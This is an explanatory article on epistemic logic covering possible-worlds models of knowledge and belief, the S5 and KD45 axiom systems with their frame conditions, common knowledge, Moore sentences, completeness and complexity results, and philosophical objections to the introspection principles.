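# Knowledge and belief in epistemic logic: S5, KD45 and the assumption that agents are aware of one another

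## What is a possible-worlds model of knowledge and belief?

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief. It gives a precise meaning to sentences such as "Ann knows that it is raining" and "Bob believes that Ann knows it", so that we can work out which sentences follow from others. Philosophers began the modern subject in the 1950s, and economists, computer scientists and linguists have since taken it up.

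Someone who lacks information cannot tell which of several possible situations is the actual one, and learning rules some of them out. Logicians call these situations *possible worlds*. An agent, which can be a person, a robot or a part of a computer network, knows a fact if it holds in every world the agent has not ruled out. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) give the example of someone walking through San Francisco on a sunny day with no news from London. San Francisco is sunny in every world the walker considers possible, but it is raining in London in only some of them. The walker therefore knows that it is sunny in San Francisco but does not know whether it is raining in London. A reliable report of sunshine in London would rule out the worlds where it is raining there.

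### Origins

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the English philosopher Ralph Strode set out a general system of rules for the logic of knowledge in 1387. The modern study of the subject starts with work by Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951 and with Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Hintikka's book, the first on the subject, explained knowing in terms of the possibilities compatible with what someone knows.

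The mathematics came from modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Rudolf Carnap suggested in the 1940s that possible worlds could give meaning to "necessarily". Several logicians developed the suggestion independently, and Saul Kripke gave it its present form in 1963. Textbooks now usually present Hintikka's theory in Kripke's terms, although Hintikka worked with "model sets", which, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology* points out, are not complete descriptions of worlds. He later called the phrase "possible worlds" a symptom of "intellectual megalomania" and preferred "scenarios". The phrase stuck, but a world in these models is complete only as far as the model describes it, so a model of a coin toss can leave out the weather.

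Early philosophical work mostly concerned a single knower. Interest in groups came from work on conventions, economics and computing. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1969 that a convention, such as stopping at a red light, depends on what drivers know about one another's knowledge, and the economist Robert Aumann defined this kind of shared knowledge mathematically in 1976. In computing, engineers already said that the sender of a data packet *knows* the packet has arrived once it receives an acknowledgement, and can then safely discard its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, made this way of speaking precise enough to use in proofs.

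### Frames, models and truth

The formal language starts from basic facts, written p, q and so on, which have no inner structure as far as the logic is concerned. Longer formulas come from ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then"). To these the language adds two operators for each agent a on a finite list fixed in advance:

- K_a φ means that agent a knows φ;
- B_a φ means that agent a believes φ.

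Here φ stands for any formula, including one that contains such operators, so K_b K_a p ("b knows that a knows p") is a formula too. The formula ¬K_a ¬φ means that a does not know that φ is false, or in other words, that a considers φ possible.

A *model* supplies what one needs to decide whether a formula is true. In the definition that van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, give, it has three parts:

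- a non-empty set W of worlds;
- for each agent a, an *accessibility relation* R_a, which is a set of pairs of worlds. The pair (w, v) belongs to R_a if, in world w, agent a considers world v possible;
- a *valuation* V, which fixes the basic facts that hold at each world.

The worlds and relations without the valuation form a *frame*. One can draw a frame as dots and arrows, with a separate set of arrows for each agent. An agent's arrows lead from each world to the worlds the agent considers possible there, and the valuation labels each world with the basic facts that are true in it.

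Truth is always truth at a particular world. The rules go from short formulas to long ones:

- a basic fact p is true at w if the valuation makes it true there;
- ¬φ is true at w if φ is not true at w;
- φ ∧ ψ is true at w if both φ and ψ are true at w;
- K_a φ is true at w if φ is true at every world v such that (w, v) is in R_a.

The last rule also applies to belief, so B_a φ is true at w if φ is true at every world compatible with a's beliefs at w. A model of both knowledge and belief therefore needs two accessibility relations for each agent, one for each operator. A model of only one of them needs a single relation R_a for each agent.

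The word "every" in the last rule has an odd consequence. If no world is accessible to a from w, then φ is false at no accessible world, so K_a φ is true at w for any φ, including a contradiction (written ⊥).

### A coin that one person has seen

A coin lies heads up on a table. Ann has looked at it and Bob has not, although he saw her look. Let h be the basic fact that the coin lies heads up. Two worlds are enough: H, where h is true, and T, where h is false. H is the actual world. The relations are:

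- for Ann, R_a = {(H, H), (T, T)};
- for Bob, R_b = {(H, H), (H, T), (T, H), (T, T)}.

Each of Ann's arrows loops from a world back to itself, because she would recognise either side if she saw it. Bob's arrows connect each world to itself and to every other world.

At H, Ann knows that the coin is heads (K_a h is true), because the only world accessible to her from H is H itself, and h is true there.

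At H, Bob does not know heads, because he has access to T, where h is false. So ¬K_b h is true at H. He does not know tails either, because he also has access to H.

*Bob knows that Ann knows which side is up.* "Ann knows which side is up" means that she knows it is heads or knows it is tails, written K_a h ∨ K_a ¬h. Bob knows this if it is true at both worlds he considers possible, H and T. It is true at H because K_a h is true there. At T, Ann's only accessible world is T, where h is false, so K_a ¬h is true. The disjunction therefore holds at both worlds, and K_b(K_a h ∨ K_a ¬h) is true at H.

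Bob still does not know which of the two things Ann knows. At H, K_b K_a h is false because Bob cannot rule out T, where Ann does not know that it is heads.

The model contains a world, T, which is not the actual world. Ann has ruled T out, but she must still consider it because Bob has not, and what she knows about Bob depends on it. If T were deleted, Bob would know in the model that the coin shows heads. Fagin and colleagues make the same point with a three-card game in which each player must consider deals they know did not happen.

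Suppose now that Bob did not see whether Ann looked. The model then needs four worlds: H and T, where she has looked, and H′ and T′, where she has not. The coin shows heads at H and H′ and tails at T and T′. Ann cannot tell H′ from T′, and Bob cannot tell any of the four apart. At H, Ann still knows that the coin shows heads, but Bob no longer knows that she knows which side is up, because he considers H′ possible, and there she does not know. H and H′ agree about the coin and differ only in what Ann knows. So a world cannot be identified with its list of basic facts, and a model for several agents may need many worlds that share the same list.

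Unlike knowledge, belief can be false. Suppose Bob glimpses the coin and takes it for tails. His belief relation is then {(H, T), (T, T)}, so T is the only world he considers possible, whichever side is up. At H, both h and B_b ¬h are true, so Bob has a false belief. The model represents this by excluding the actual world, H, from the worlds accessible to him.

### What everyone knows and what is common knowledge

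Let G be a fixed group of agents. "Everyone in G knows φ", written E_G φ, is short for the conjunction of K_a φ for each a in G. Since E_G φ is itself a formula, the operator can be applied again, so E_G E_G φ means that everyone in G knows that everyone in G knows φ. The formula φ is *common knowledge* in G, written C_G φ, if every formula in the infinite sequence E_G φ, E_G E_G φ, E_G E_G E_G φ, ... is true.

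No finite formula built from the K operators expresses common knowledge, so logicians add C_G to the language as a new operator. A world is *reachable* from w if one can get there in one or more steps, each following an arrow that belongs to some member of G. E_G φ is true at w if φ is true at all the worlds one step away, E_G E_G φ is true at w if φ is true at all the worlds exactly two steps away, and so on. C_G φ is therefore true at w exactly when φ is true at every world reachable from w, which means we can evaluate it without checking infinitely many formulas.

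In the two-world coin model, where G consists of Ann and Bob, Bob's arrows lead from H to both H and T. "Ann knows which side is up" is true at both worlds, so it is common knowledge at H. "The coin lies heads up" is not common knowledge, because it is false at T. Not even everyone in G knows it, since Bob does not.

Everyone can know something without its being common knowledge. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with the standard example, the muddy children puzzle. Suppose two children both have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Let m be "at least one child is muddy". Each sees a muddy child, so both know m. But the first child considers it possible that only the second is muddy. In that world, the second child sees a clean forehead and considers it possible that nobody is muddy, so two steps lead to a world where m is false. Both children know m,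 but the first does not know that the second knows it, so m is not common knowledge.

Their father now says aloud, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead", and repeatedly asks whether either of them knows if their own forehead is muddy. Both children had already seen that his statement was true, but it removes the arrows to the world where both are clean and so makes m common knowledge. Both answer no to his first question. Each then reasons that the other would have said yes on seeing a clean forehead, so both answer yes to the second. If the father had not made the statement, they would have kept answering no however many times he asked. The same would have happened if he had told each child privately, without the other noticing.

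Economists write the same models in another notation. Following Aumann, they divide the worlds into cells separately for each agent, putting two worlds in the same cell if the agent cannot tell them apart. Ann's cells are {H} and {T}, and Bob has the single cell {H, T}. A fact is represented by an *event*, the set of worlds where it holds, and an agent knows the event at a world if it contains the agent's whole cell there. The event "heads" is {H}, which contains Ann's cell at H but not Bob's, so Ann knows heads at H and Bob does not, as the truth clause also showed. Fagin and colleagues prove that every formula is true at the same worlds in both notations, provided each accessibility relation divides the worlds into cells in this way.

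### Validity and necessitation

Logicians are interested less in Ann and Bob than in what holds for any agents. A formula is *valid in a model* if it is true at every world of the model. It is *valid in a frame* if it is true at every world under every valuation on the frame, and *valid in a class of frames* if it is valid in every frame in the class.

The coin shows the difference. "Bob does not know heads" is true at both H and T, so it is valid in the coin model. It is not valid in the frame underneath, because a different valuation could make h true at both worlds (a coin with two heads, say), and then Bob would know it. "Ann knows which side is up" is valid in that frame, since with Ann's arrows she knows whether h is true however one labels the worlds. It fails in other frames, where Ann is as badly placed as Bob. An example of a formula valid in all frames is the *distribution* principle,

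K_a(φ → ψ) → (K_a φ → K_a ψ).

If "φ implies ψ" holds at every world accessible to a, and φ does too, then so does ψ.

*Necessitation* is the rule that if φ is valid, then K_a φ is valid for every agent a. It holds because a valid formula is true at every world, including those a considers possible. The rule differs from the formula φ → K_a φ, which would mean that agents know everything that is true. That formula fails at H, where the coin lies heads up and Bob does not know it.

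In a formal proof system, necessitation lets one pass from a theorem φ to the theorem K_a φ. For example, one can prove that whoever knows "p and q" knows p. The formula (p ∧ q) → p is a law of propositional logic, so by necessitation K_a((p ∧ q) → p) is a theorem. Distribution then gives K_a(p ∧ q) → K_a p. Fagin and colleagues prove that the laws of propositional logic, distribution, necessitation and modus ponens (from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ) together yield exactly the formulas valid in every frame.

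These principles hold whatever the arrows look like, and they imply that everyone knows every theorem, including theorems about other agents, and all the consequences of what they know. Hintikka recognized in 1962 that people are not like this, since someone may know p and fail to notice that q follows. One common response is to read K_a φ as *implicit* knowledge, meaning that agent a's information implies that φ is true, whether or not a has worked it out. A chapter of lecture notes on modal logic, also titled *Epistemic Logic*, uses this reading.

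Any further assumptions about knowledge or belief must come from restrictions on the accessibility relations, and two sets of restrictions are standard. In S5, the usual logic of knowledge, the worlds an agent considers possible are exactly those the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. In KD45, the usual logic of belief, an agent's beliefs may be false but never contradict one another.

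## What do S5 and KD45 require of an agent, and what follows?

S5 and KD45 both contain the laws of propositional logic, modus ponens, necessitation and the distribution principle, which logicians call axiom K. They differ in the further axioms they add. Each of those axioms goes with a condition on the arrows:

| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on R_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | K_a(φ → ψ) → (K_a φ → K_a ψ) | a knows what follows from what a knows | none |
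| T | K_a φ → φ | what a knows is true | reflexive: every world has an arrow to itself |
| D | ¬K_a ⊥ | a does not know a contradiction | serial: every world has an arrow to some world |
| 4 | K_a φ → K_a K_a φ | if a knows something, a knows that a knows it | transitive: if w has an arrow to v, and v to u, then w has one to u |
| 5 | ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ | if a does not know something, a knows that a does not know it | Euclidean: if w has arrows to v and to u, then v has one to u |
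| B | φ → K_a ¬K_a ¬φ | if something is true, a knows that a considers it possible | symmetric: if w has an arrow to v, then v has one to w |

S5 consists of the axioms K, T, 4 and 5. KD45 replaces T with D and uses B_a in place of K_a. Axioms 4 and 5 are called *positive* and *negative introspection*, and philosophers have criticized both, especially 5.

### Why the axioms match the arrows

Axiom T is valid in exactly the reflexive frames, those in which every world has an arrow to itself. If K_a φ is true at a world w of a reflexive frame, then φ is true at every world accessible from w, including w itself, so T is valid in the frame. Conversely, suppose some world w has no arrow to itself, and let p be false at w and true everywhere else. All of w's arrows lead to worlds where p is true, so K_a p is true at w although p is false there, and T fails.

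Axiom 5 holds whenever R_a is Euclidean. Suppose ¬K_a φ is true at w. Then φ is false at some world u accessible from w. Let v be any world accessible from w. Since R_a is Euclidean, u is also accessible from v, so K_a φ is false at v. This holds for every v accessible from w, so K_a ¬K_a φ is true at w.

Now suppose R_a is not Euclidean, so that some w has arrows to v and to u while v has none to u. Make p false at u and true everywhere else. At w, agent a does not know p, because w has an arrow to u. At v, agent a knows p, because v has no arrow to the only world where p is false. Since w has an arrow to v, K_a ¬K_a p is false at w, so axiom 5 fails there. The proofs for 4 and B work the same way, with a valuation that singles out one world.

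These results concern frames, and the converse halves can fail for a single model. Fagin and colleagues give an example with two worlds, s and t, and one basic fact p, true at both. One arrow goes from s to t and another from t to itself. The relation is not reflexive, because s has no arrow to itself, but every theorem of S5 is true at both worlds. Every formula has the same truth value at s and t, because p is true at both and the agent can access only t from either. If we make p false at s, axiom T fails there.

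In S5, B and 4 follow from T and 5, so listing 4 among the axioms is only a convention. Let R_a be reflexive and Euclidean, and suppose w has an arrow to v. Since w also has an arrow to itself, the Euclidean condition gives v an arrow back to w, so R_a is symmetric. If v also has an arrow to u, then v has arrows to both w and u, so w has one to u, and R_a is transitive. In KD45, 4 has to be a separate axiom, since a serial and Euclidean relation may not be transitive.

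A relation that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive is an *equivalence relation*. Seriality, symmetry and transitivity define the same relations, so KB4, the logic of symmetric and transitive relations, differs from S5 only in allowing worlds that none of an agent's arrows enter or leave.

### Cells

An equivalence relation divides the worlds into the cells that economists start from. Each world has arrows to every world in its own cell and to no world outside it.

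Equivalence relations arise whenever knowledge comes from observation. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe two processors and three variables x, y and z, each either 0 or 1. Processor a can read x and y, and processor b can read y and z. Write 010 for the state where x is 0, y is 1 and z is 0. Processor a cannot distinguish 010 from 011, which differ only in z, so these two states form one of the four cells in a's partition. Processor b cannot distinguish 010 from 110. "Looks the same to a" is an equivalence relation whatever a can observe, so all the S5 axioms hold without any assumption that a processor reflects on itself.

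In KD45, R_a(w) is the set of worlds that agent a's arrows lead to from a world w. This set is not empty, because the arrows are serial. Each world in it has an arrow to itself and to every other world in it, because the arrows are Euclidean. No arrow leads out of it, because they are transitive. So R_a(w) is a cell like those of S5, and the agent's arrows from any world in it lead to all the worlds in it and no others.

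In KD45, unlike in S5, w may lie outside the cell. KD45 does not require an arrow from w to itself, or one back to w from the worlds the agent considers possible. *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic* (Holliday and Icard, 2010) calls such models *quasi-partitions*. An agent's beliefs are true at every world of the cell, so they are all true if the actual world is in it. If the actual world lies outside the cell, some of them may be false.

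### Bob misled

Let the coin lie heads up again. Ann has looked at it, and this time she tells Bob that it shows tails. He believes her. Ann's belief relation is {(H, H), (T, T)}, and Bob's is {(H, T), (T, T)}, as it was when he misjudged the coin at a glimpse. Bob's relation meets all three conditions of KD45:

- It is serial, because H has an arrow to T, and T has one to itself.
- It is transitive. The only ways to take two steps are from H to T to T and from T to T to T, and the relation contains both direct arrows, (H, T) and (T, T).
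- It is Euclidean. Each world has an arrow to T and to nothing else, so the condition asks only for an arrow from T to T.

The relation is not reflexive, since H has no arrow to itself, and it is not symmetric, since T has no arrow back to H. Bob's cell is {T}, which does not contain the actual world H. At H he believes tails, so B_b ¬h → ¬h is false there and axiom T fails. Axiom B also fails at H. The coin shows heads, but Bob believes he has ruled heads out, so he does not believe that he considers heads possible.

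His introspection, however, is perfect. He believes that he believes tails, and he believes that he does not believe heads. His mistake about the coin also makes him wrong about Ann. She believes tails at T, so Bob believes that she believes tails. Ann has access only to H, where Bob believes tails, so she correctly believes that he is mistaken.

### An agent's view of its own beliefs

Although a KD45 agent can have false beliefs, it always believes that its own beliefs are true. The formula

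B_a(B_a φ → φ)

is valid for every φ. The cells show why. At any world v that a considers possible, v is among the worlds accessible from v. So if B_a φ is true at v, then φ is true at v as well.

There is also a short proof from the axioms. If a believes φ, it also believes the weaker statement "if I believe φ, then φ". If a does not believe φ, then by axiom 5 it believes that it does not, and the same statement follows from that belief. The proof uses neither D nor 4, so negative introspection alone is enough to produce this confidence.

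*The Relationship between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty*, a 2013 paper, shows that φ is provable in S5 exactly when "the agent believes φ" is provable in KD45. The theorem concerns a single agent, and the same operator stands for knowledge in S5 and belief in KD45. A KD45 agent therefore believes that its beliefs obey all the S5 laws of knowledge.

Most people would grant that some of their beliefs are probably false. In *Some Formal Semantics for Epistemic Modesty*, Steinsvold (2020) shows that KD45 is inconsistent, under the usual semantics, with the axiom of epistemic modesty, which is the statement that some of one's own rational beliefs are false. Let a proposition be any set of worlds. If a believed that it had some false belief, then for each world v in its cell, some proposition would be true throughout the cell but false at v. This is impossible because v belongs to the cell. Steinsvold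 keeps both KD45 and modesty by changing the semantics. One proposal gives the quantifier "some" a different meaning, and the other replaces accessibility relations with a topology on the worlds.

An agent need not have the same confidence in anyone else. At H, Ann believes that the coin shows heads and that Bob believes it shows tails, so B_a(B_b ¬h → ¬h) is false. In KD45, agents can hold opposite beliefs and each know about the disagreement.

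This cannot happen in S5, because if one agent knows φ, then φ is true, so no other agent can know ¬φ. Lomuscio, van der Meyden and Ryan (2018), in *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that K_a φ → ¬K_b ¬φ is valid, even though each axiom of S5 mentions only one agent. Similarly, if Bob knows that Ann knows φ, he knows φ himself, because by necessitation he knows that whatever Ann knows is true. The corresponding inference fails for belief, since Ann believes that Bob believes tails but does not believe tails herself.

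Links beyond these need extra axioms. Lomuscio and colleagues give the example of a central librarian who knows everything the other agents know. The axiom K_i φ → K_j φ represents this for every agent i, where j is the librarian.

### Operators inside operators

For one agent, formulas such as K_a K_a ¬K_a p never need to be that long. In S5, as van Ditmarsch and colleagues list them, these equivalences hold:

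- K_a K_a φ ↔ K_a φ
- K_a ¬K_a φ ↔ ¬K_a φ
- K_a(K_a φ ∨ ψ) ↔ (K_a φ ∨ K_a ψ)
- K_a(¬K_a φ ∨ ψ) ↔ (¬K_a φ ∨ K_a ψ)

In both S5 and KD45, what an agent knows or believes is the same at every world in its cell, so a statement about it can move outside the operator. For example, "a knows that either p is true or a does not know q" is equivalent to "either a knows p or a does not know q". Repeating such steps turns any formula about a single agent into an equivalent one with no nested operators.

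A complete description of one agent's situation therefore consists only of which basic facts are true and which combinations of facts the agent considers possible. According to *Reasoning Under the Principle of Maximum Entropy for Modal Logics* (2013), if the basic facts allow N combinations of truth and falsity, there are N × 2^(N−1) such situations in S5 and N × (2^N − 1) in KD45.

If the only basic fact is which side the coin shows, N is 2, and the formulas give 4 possible situations for S5 and 6 for KD45. In S5, the coin shows heads or tails, and the agent either knows which or does not. KD45 adds the two situations in which the agent is sure of the wrong side. With two basic facts, there are 32 situations for S5 and 60 for KD45.

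With a second agent, the outer operator can make a difference. In the original coin model, K_a h is true at H but K_b K_a h is not. K_b K_a h does not reduce to K_b h either, since Bob might have seen the coin himself without knowing whether Ann had.

Adding another operator, such as "everyone knows that", can change whether a statement is true, however many operators it already has. In the muddy children puzzle, suppose k children are muddy and the father has not yet spoken. Fagin and colleagues show that "at least one child is muddy" stays true when "everyone knows that" is put in front of it k − 1 times, but not k times.

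Two agents and one basic fact are enough to allow infinitely many different situations. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues illustrate this with a row of worlds, which can have any length. Arrows for a and arrows for b alternate between neighbours, and p is false everywhere except perhaps at the far end. Finding out from the near end whether p is true at the far end takes a formula with about as many nested operators as there are steps between them.

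### "It is raining, and I do not believe that it is"

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that there is something absurd about asserting "p, but I do not believe p", even though the sentence is not a contradiction. It is true of anyone who has missed the fact that p, and other people can say so. Hintikka gave a chapter of *Knowledge and Belief* to such sentences. In KD45, the person such a sentence is about cannot believe it, which explains the absurdity.

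Suppose B_a(p ∧ ¬B_a p) were true at some world. Then a would believe both parts:

1. B_a p, the first part.
2. B_a ¬B_a p, the second part.
3. B_a B_a p, from step 1 by axiom 4.
4. B_a ⊥, from steps 2 and 3.

Step 4 contradicts axiom D.

The proof uses positive introspection and consistency but not negative introspection. Yamada (2026) shows in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that consistency (D) and negative introspection (5) would not be enough without positive introspection (4). The counterexample has three worlds, with p true only at the second. The first world has an arrow only to the second, while the second and third have arrows to themselves and to each other. This relation is serial and Euclidean. At the second world p is true, but the agent does not believe it, because it considers the third world possible and p is false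 there. At the first world the agent considers only the second possible, so it believes "p, and I do not believe p". Transitivity would rule this out by requiring an arrow from the first world to the third.

Learning that such a sentence is true makes it false. In the original coin model, Ann can truthfully tell Bob, "It is heads, and you do not know it." Bob then discards T, where the coin shows tails. Only H remains, so he now knows it is heads, and Ann's sentence is no longer true. Holliday and Icard call a sentence *self-refuting* if learning it always has this effect. They also recall a related argument, Fitch's paradox, which says that if p is an unknown truth, nobody can know that p is an unknown truth.

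Not every sentence with this behaviour looks like Moore's. Yamada defines φ as *unbelievable* for an agent if B_a φ is true at no world of any model of the logic in question, and as *unknowable* if φ ∧ B_a φ is true at none. (This counts any true belief as knowledge.) For one agent, in both KD45 and S5, Yamada proves that the following are equivalent:

- φ is unbelievable;
- φ is unknowable;
- φ is equivalent to φ ∧ ¬B_a φ, that is, to "φ, and a does not believe φ".

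The first two conditions are equivalent. If a believes φ at some world, then φ is true throughout a's cell. The cell is not empty, and at any world in it φ is true and a believes it. By the third condition, every sentence that a cannot believe is equivalent to a Moore sentence. Holliday and Icard had already proved that in S5 these conditions are equivalent to two others: announcing φ when it is true always removes some world, and announcing it often enough always makes it false.

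Yamada also gives a mechanical test for whether φ is believable. Using reductions like those above, one first rewrites φ as a list of cases joined by "or". Each case states some plain facts, some things the agent believes and some things it considers possible. Then φ is believable exactly if one can choose some of these cases so that two conditions hold. First, some possible state of the facts fits all the beliefs in the chosen cases and the plain facts of at least one of them. Second, each thing the chosen cases describe as possible is true in some state that fits in this way.

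Moore's sentence becomes a single case, "p is true, and the agent considers ¬p possible". To believe it, the agent would need p to be true at every world in its cell, which leaves no world where ¬p is true, so the sentence fails the test. However, an agent can believe "either p is true and I do not believe p, or q is true and I do not believe q" if it is sure that exactly one of p and q is true but has no idea which. Its cell then contains a world where only p is true and a world where only q is true, and the sentence is true at both. So a KD45 agent can believe that there is a truth it does not believe, although it cannot believe that one of its beliefs is false.

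With several agents, the three equivalences still hold for each agent separately, but the fact an agent misses can be about someone else's beliefs. One of Yamada's examples amounts to "Ann believes p, and Bob does not believe that she does", which Ann can believe but Bob cannot.

Which sentences an agent can believe depends on the axioms. With axiom K alone, an agent can believe any sentence, since an agent with no accessible worlds believes everything. Adding D makes only contradictions unbelievable. This no longer holds if the language can also express an agent's *assumption*, its strongest belief, which is true at exactly the worlds the agent considers possible. Yamada discusses a sentence from game theory, the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox: "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong." This sentence cannot be true even if we require only that the two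 agents be consistent. The paradox comes from self-reference, as in Russell's paradox, not from introspection.

### Are these axioms all there is?

A proof system is *sound* for a class of frames if it proves only formulas valid in that class, and *complete* if it proves all of them. For any number of agents, S5 is sound and complete for frames with equivalence relations, and KD45 for serial, transitive and Euclidean frames. So every law of knowledge or belief that holds in all such frames follows from the axioms.

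The standard proof of completeness builds a single model whose worlds are maximal consistent sets of formulas. A set is *consistent* if the system cannot refute any finite part of it, and *maximal* if adding any other formula would make it inconsistent. A maximal consistent set contains exactly one of φ and ¬φ for every φ, just as a world makes exactly one of them true. A set Γ has an arrow for agent a to a set Δ if Δ contains every φ for which K_a φ is in Γ. One then shows that a formula is true at a world exactly if it belongs to that set. If the system does not prove φ, then ¬φ is consistent and belongs to some maximal consistent set, so φ is false at that world.

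The last step is to use the axioms to show that the arrows have the required properties. Axiom T, for example, ensures that every maximal set containing K_a φ also contains φ, so each maximal set has an arrow to itself.

Common knowledge requires an additional axiom and an induction rule. The axiom, C_G φ → E_G(φ ∧ C_G φ), means that if φ is common knowledge, everyone knows both φ and that φ is common knowledge. The rule allows us to infer φ → C_G ψ from φ → E_G(ψ ∧ φ). The completeness proof also has to change, because of infinite sets such as the one containing "everyone knows p", "everyone knows that everyone knows p" and so on, together with "p is not common knowledge". Every finite part of this set can be true in some model, so the set counts as consistent and the canonical model would contain a world for it, even though the whole set cannot be true in any model. Logicians therefore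 build a separate finite model for each formula.

### How hard is it to check a formula?

A formula is *satisfiable* if it is true at some world of some model in the class. Deciding this also settles validity, since φ is valid exactly if ¬φ is not satisfiable. A computer can always decide it in principle, because a satisfiable formula of length n is true in some model with at most 2^n worlds. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the difficulty for S5 and KD45:

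| Language | Satisfiability |
|---|---|
| one agent | NP-complete |
| two or more agents | PSPACE-complete |
| two or more agents, with common knowledge | EXPTIME-complete |

NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and EXPTIME contains those it can solve in exponential time. A "complete" problem is as hard as any in its class.

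With one agent, a satisfiable formula has a model with no more worlds than the formula has symbols, which serves as the certificate. In this sense, reasoning about a single introspective agent is no harder than propositional logic. With two agents, a fairly short formula can require a model with exponentially many worlds, which branch as one agent considers what the other considers possible. A program can still explore the branches one at a time, reusing its memory. Common knowledge can make the branches exponentially long, and then this method fails.

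The first jump in complexity occurs because nested operators no longer collapse. In logics without negative introspection, such as the one with only K, T and 4, this happens even with one agent, and satisfiability is already PSPACE-complete.

Programs now handle many NP-complete problems well in practice, but van Ditmarsch and colleagues know of no general approach that does the same for PSPACE-complete ones. With common knowledge, it is certain that no algorithm can decide every case in time polynomial in the formula's length.

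Checking whether a formula is true in a given model is much easier. A program can work from the shortest subformulas to the longest, marking whether each is true at each world. The number of steps is roughly proportional to the length of the formula times the size of the model. The model may be large, however. If 20 basic facts can vary independently, it has over a million worlds.

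## Which of these requirements are disputed, and can knowledge and belief share one model?

Almost nobody disputes axiom T, the principle that what one knows is true. Nearly everything else in S5 has critics, and negative introspection has the most.

### Not knowing that one does not know

Ann has told Bob that the coin shows tails, when in fact it shows heads, and he believes her. He does not know that it shows tails, because it does not. By axiom 5 he should then know that he does not know it. But Bob thinks he does know it, since Ann has looked and has told him. Step by step:

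1. ¬K_b ¬h, by axiom T, because h is true.
2. B_b K_b ¬h, because Bob takes himself to know that the coin shows tails.
3. ¬B_b ¬K_b ¬h, from step 2, because his beliefs are consistent.
4. ¬K_b ¬K_b ¬h, from step 3, because he believes whatever he knows.

Steps 1 and 4 contradict axiom 5. The argument needs only one person who mistakenly believes that they know something. (In English, "Bob does not know that it is tails" suggests that it is tails. The formula ¬K_b ¬h has no such implication.)

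*Logic 2*, a textbook of modal logic, also gives an argument that the relation is not symmetric, although T and 5 together would make it so. In the ordinary world, someone has hands and knows it. In another world, the same person is a brain in a vat with exactly the same experiences. The brain cannot rule out the ordinary world, so an arrow leads there from the vat world. No arrow leads back, because someone who knows that they have hands has ruled out being a handless brain. A sceptic would add the missing arrow and conclude that nobody knows they have hands. Anyone who wants S5 for everyday knowledge has to agree with the sceptic or leave the vat world out of the model.

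Hintikka also rejected axiom 5, although some papers, including one by Lomuscio and colleagues, say he originally proposed S5 as a model of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted axiom 4 in 1962 and argued against 5. For Hintikka, the alternatives to a situation are those in which the agent knows at least as much as in that situation. The relation is not symmetric, because a situation in which the agent has learned something more is an alternative to the present one, but the present one, where the agent knows less, is not an alternative to it. His use of model sets makes an exact match difficult, but the closest standard systems are S4 (axioms K, T and 4) for knowledge and KD4 for belief.

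The best defence of axiom 5 is that it suits agents that make no mistakes, though this excludes people. The lecture notes *Epistemic Logic* describe an artificial agent with a finite database that receives only true information. The agent knows whatever follows from the database, and it can scan the database to find out what it knows and what it does not, so both introspection axioms are reasonable. Bob's predicament cannot arise, because the agent never stores anything false.

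One could also weaken the axiom so that it applies only to truths: (φ ∧ ¬K_a φ) → K_a ¬K_a φ. Bob is no longer a counterexample, since what he believes is false. But a true belief can also fall short of knowledge. Suppose a woman correctly believes she is looking at a barn, but it is the only real one in a valley that, unknown to her, is full of fakes. Her belief does not seem to be knowledge, because she could so easily have been wrong. If it isn't, she is a counterexample to the weaker axiom, because she thinks she knows and so does not know that she doesn't. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who in 1963 used cases of justified true belief without knowledge to refute a traditional definition of knowledge.

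None of this counts against negative introspection for belief. Bob is wrong about what he knows, but he is right about what he believes.

### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Positive introspection for knowledge, which philosophers call the KK principle, has more defenders. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs Hintikka's argument for it, which starts from a demanding notion of evidence. Evidence for p is *conclusive* if no further inquiry could give one a reason to stop believing p. If the evidence left open the possibility that one does not know p, further inquiry might reveal that one does not know it, which would be a reason to stop believing it. So conclusive evidence for p must rule out that possibility. If knowledge requires conclusive evidence, anyone who knows p can know that they know it.

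Hintikka thought that many philosophers used this concept of knowledge, but he did not recommend it. He objected that conclusive evidence makes further inquiry pointless. Everyday knowledge seems to require less. Reliabilists, for example, hold that it is, roughly, a true belief that comes from a reliable process, and someone can have such a belief without knowing anything about the process.

Timothy Williamson has a more general argument against KK, based on the idea that someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it. Dutant, in *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*, sets it out with the example of Mr Magoo, who is looking at a tree and judging its height by eye. His estimates can be off by an inch either way. Let p_i mean that the tree is i inches tall. The argument makes these assumptions:

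- The tree is 100 inches tall, and Magoo knows that it is not 0 inches tall.
- What he knows is true, and he knows whatever follows from it.
- If the tree's height is i + 1 inches, he cannot rule out that it is i inches. Even if he judged correctly that it was not, he could easily have made the same judgement about a tree of i inches. This is the *margin for error*.
- He knows that he has this margin for error.
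- The KK principle holds.

It then goes as follows:

1. K ¬p_0, by assumption.
2. K K ¬p_0, from step 1 by KK.
3. K(K ¬p_0 → ¬p_1), because he knows his margin for error.
4. K ¬p_1, from steps 2 and 3.

The same reasoning leads from K ¬p_1 to K ¬p_2, and after 100 rounds to K ¬p_100. So Magoo knows that the tree is not 100 inches tall, which is impossible because the tree is 100 inches tall.

Williamson concludes that KK is false. His model has one world for each height, with arrows between heights that differ by at most an inch. The relation is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. If the tree is 100 inches tall, Magoo knows that it is not 102, since he can access only 99, 100 and 101. But he does not know that he knows this, because at 101 he could access 102.

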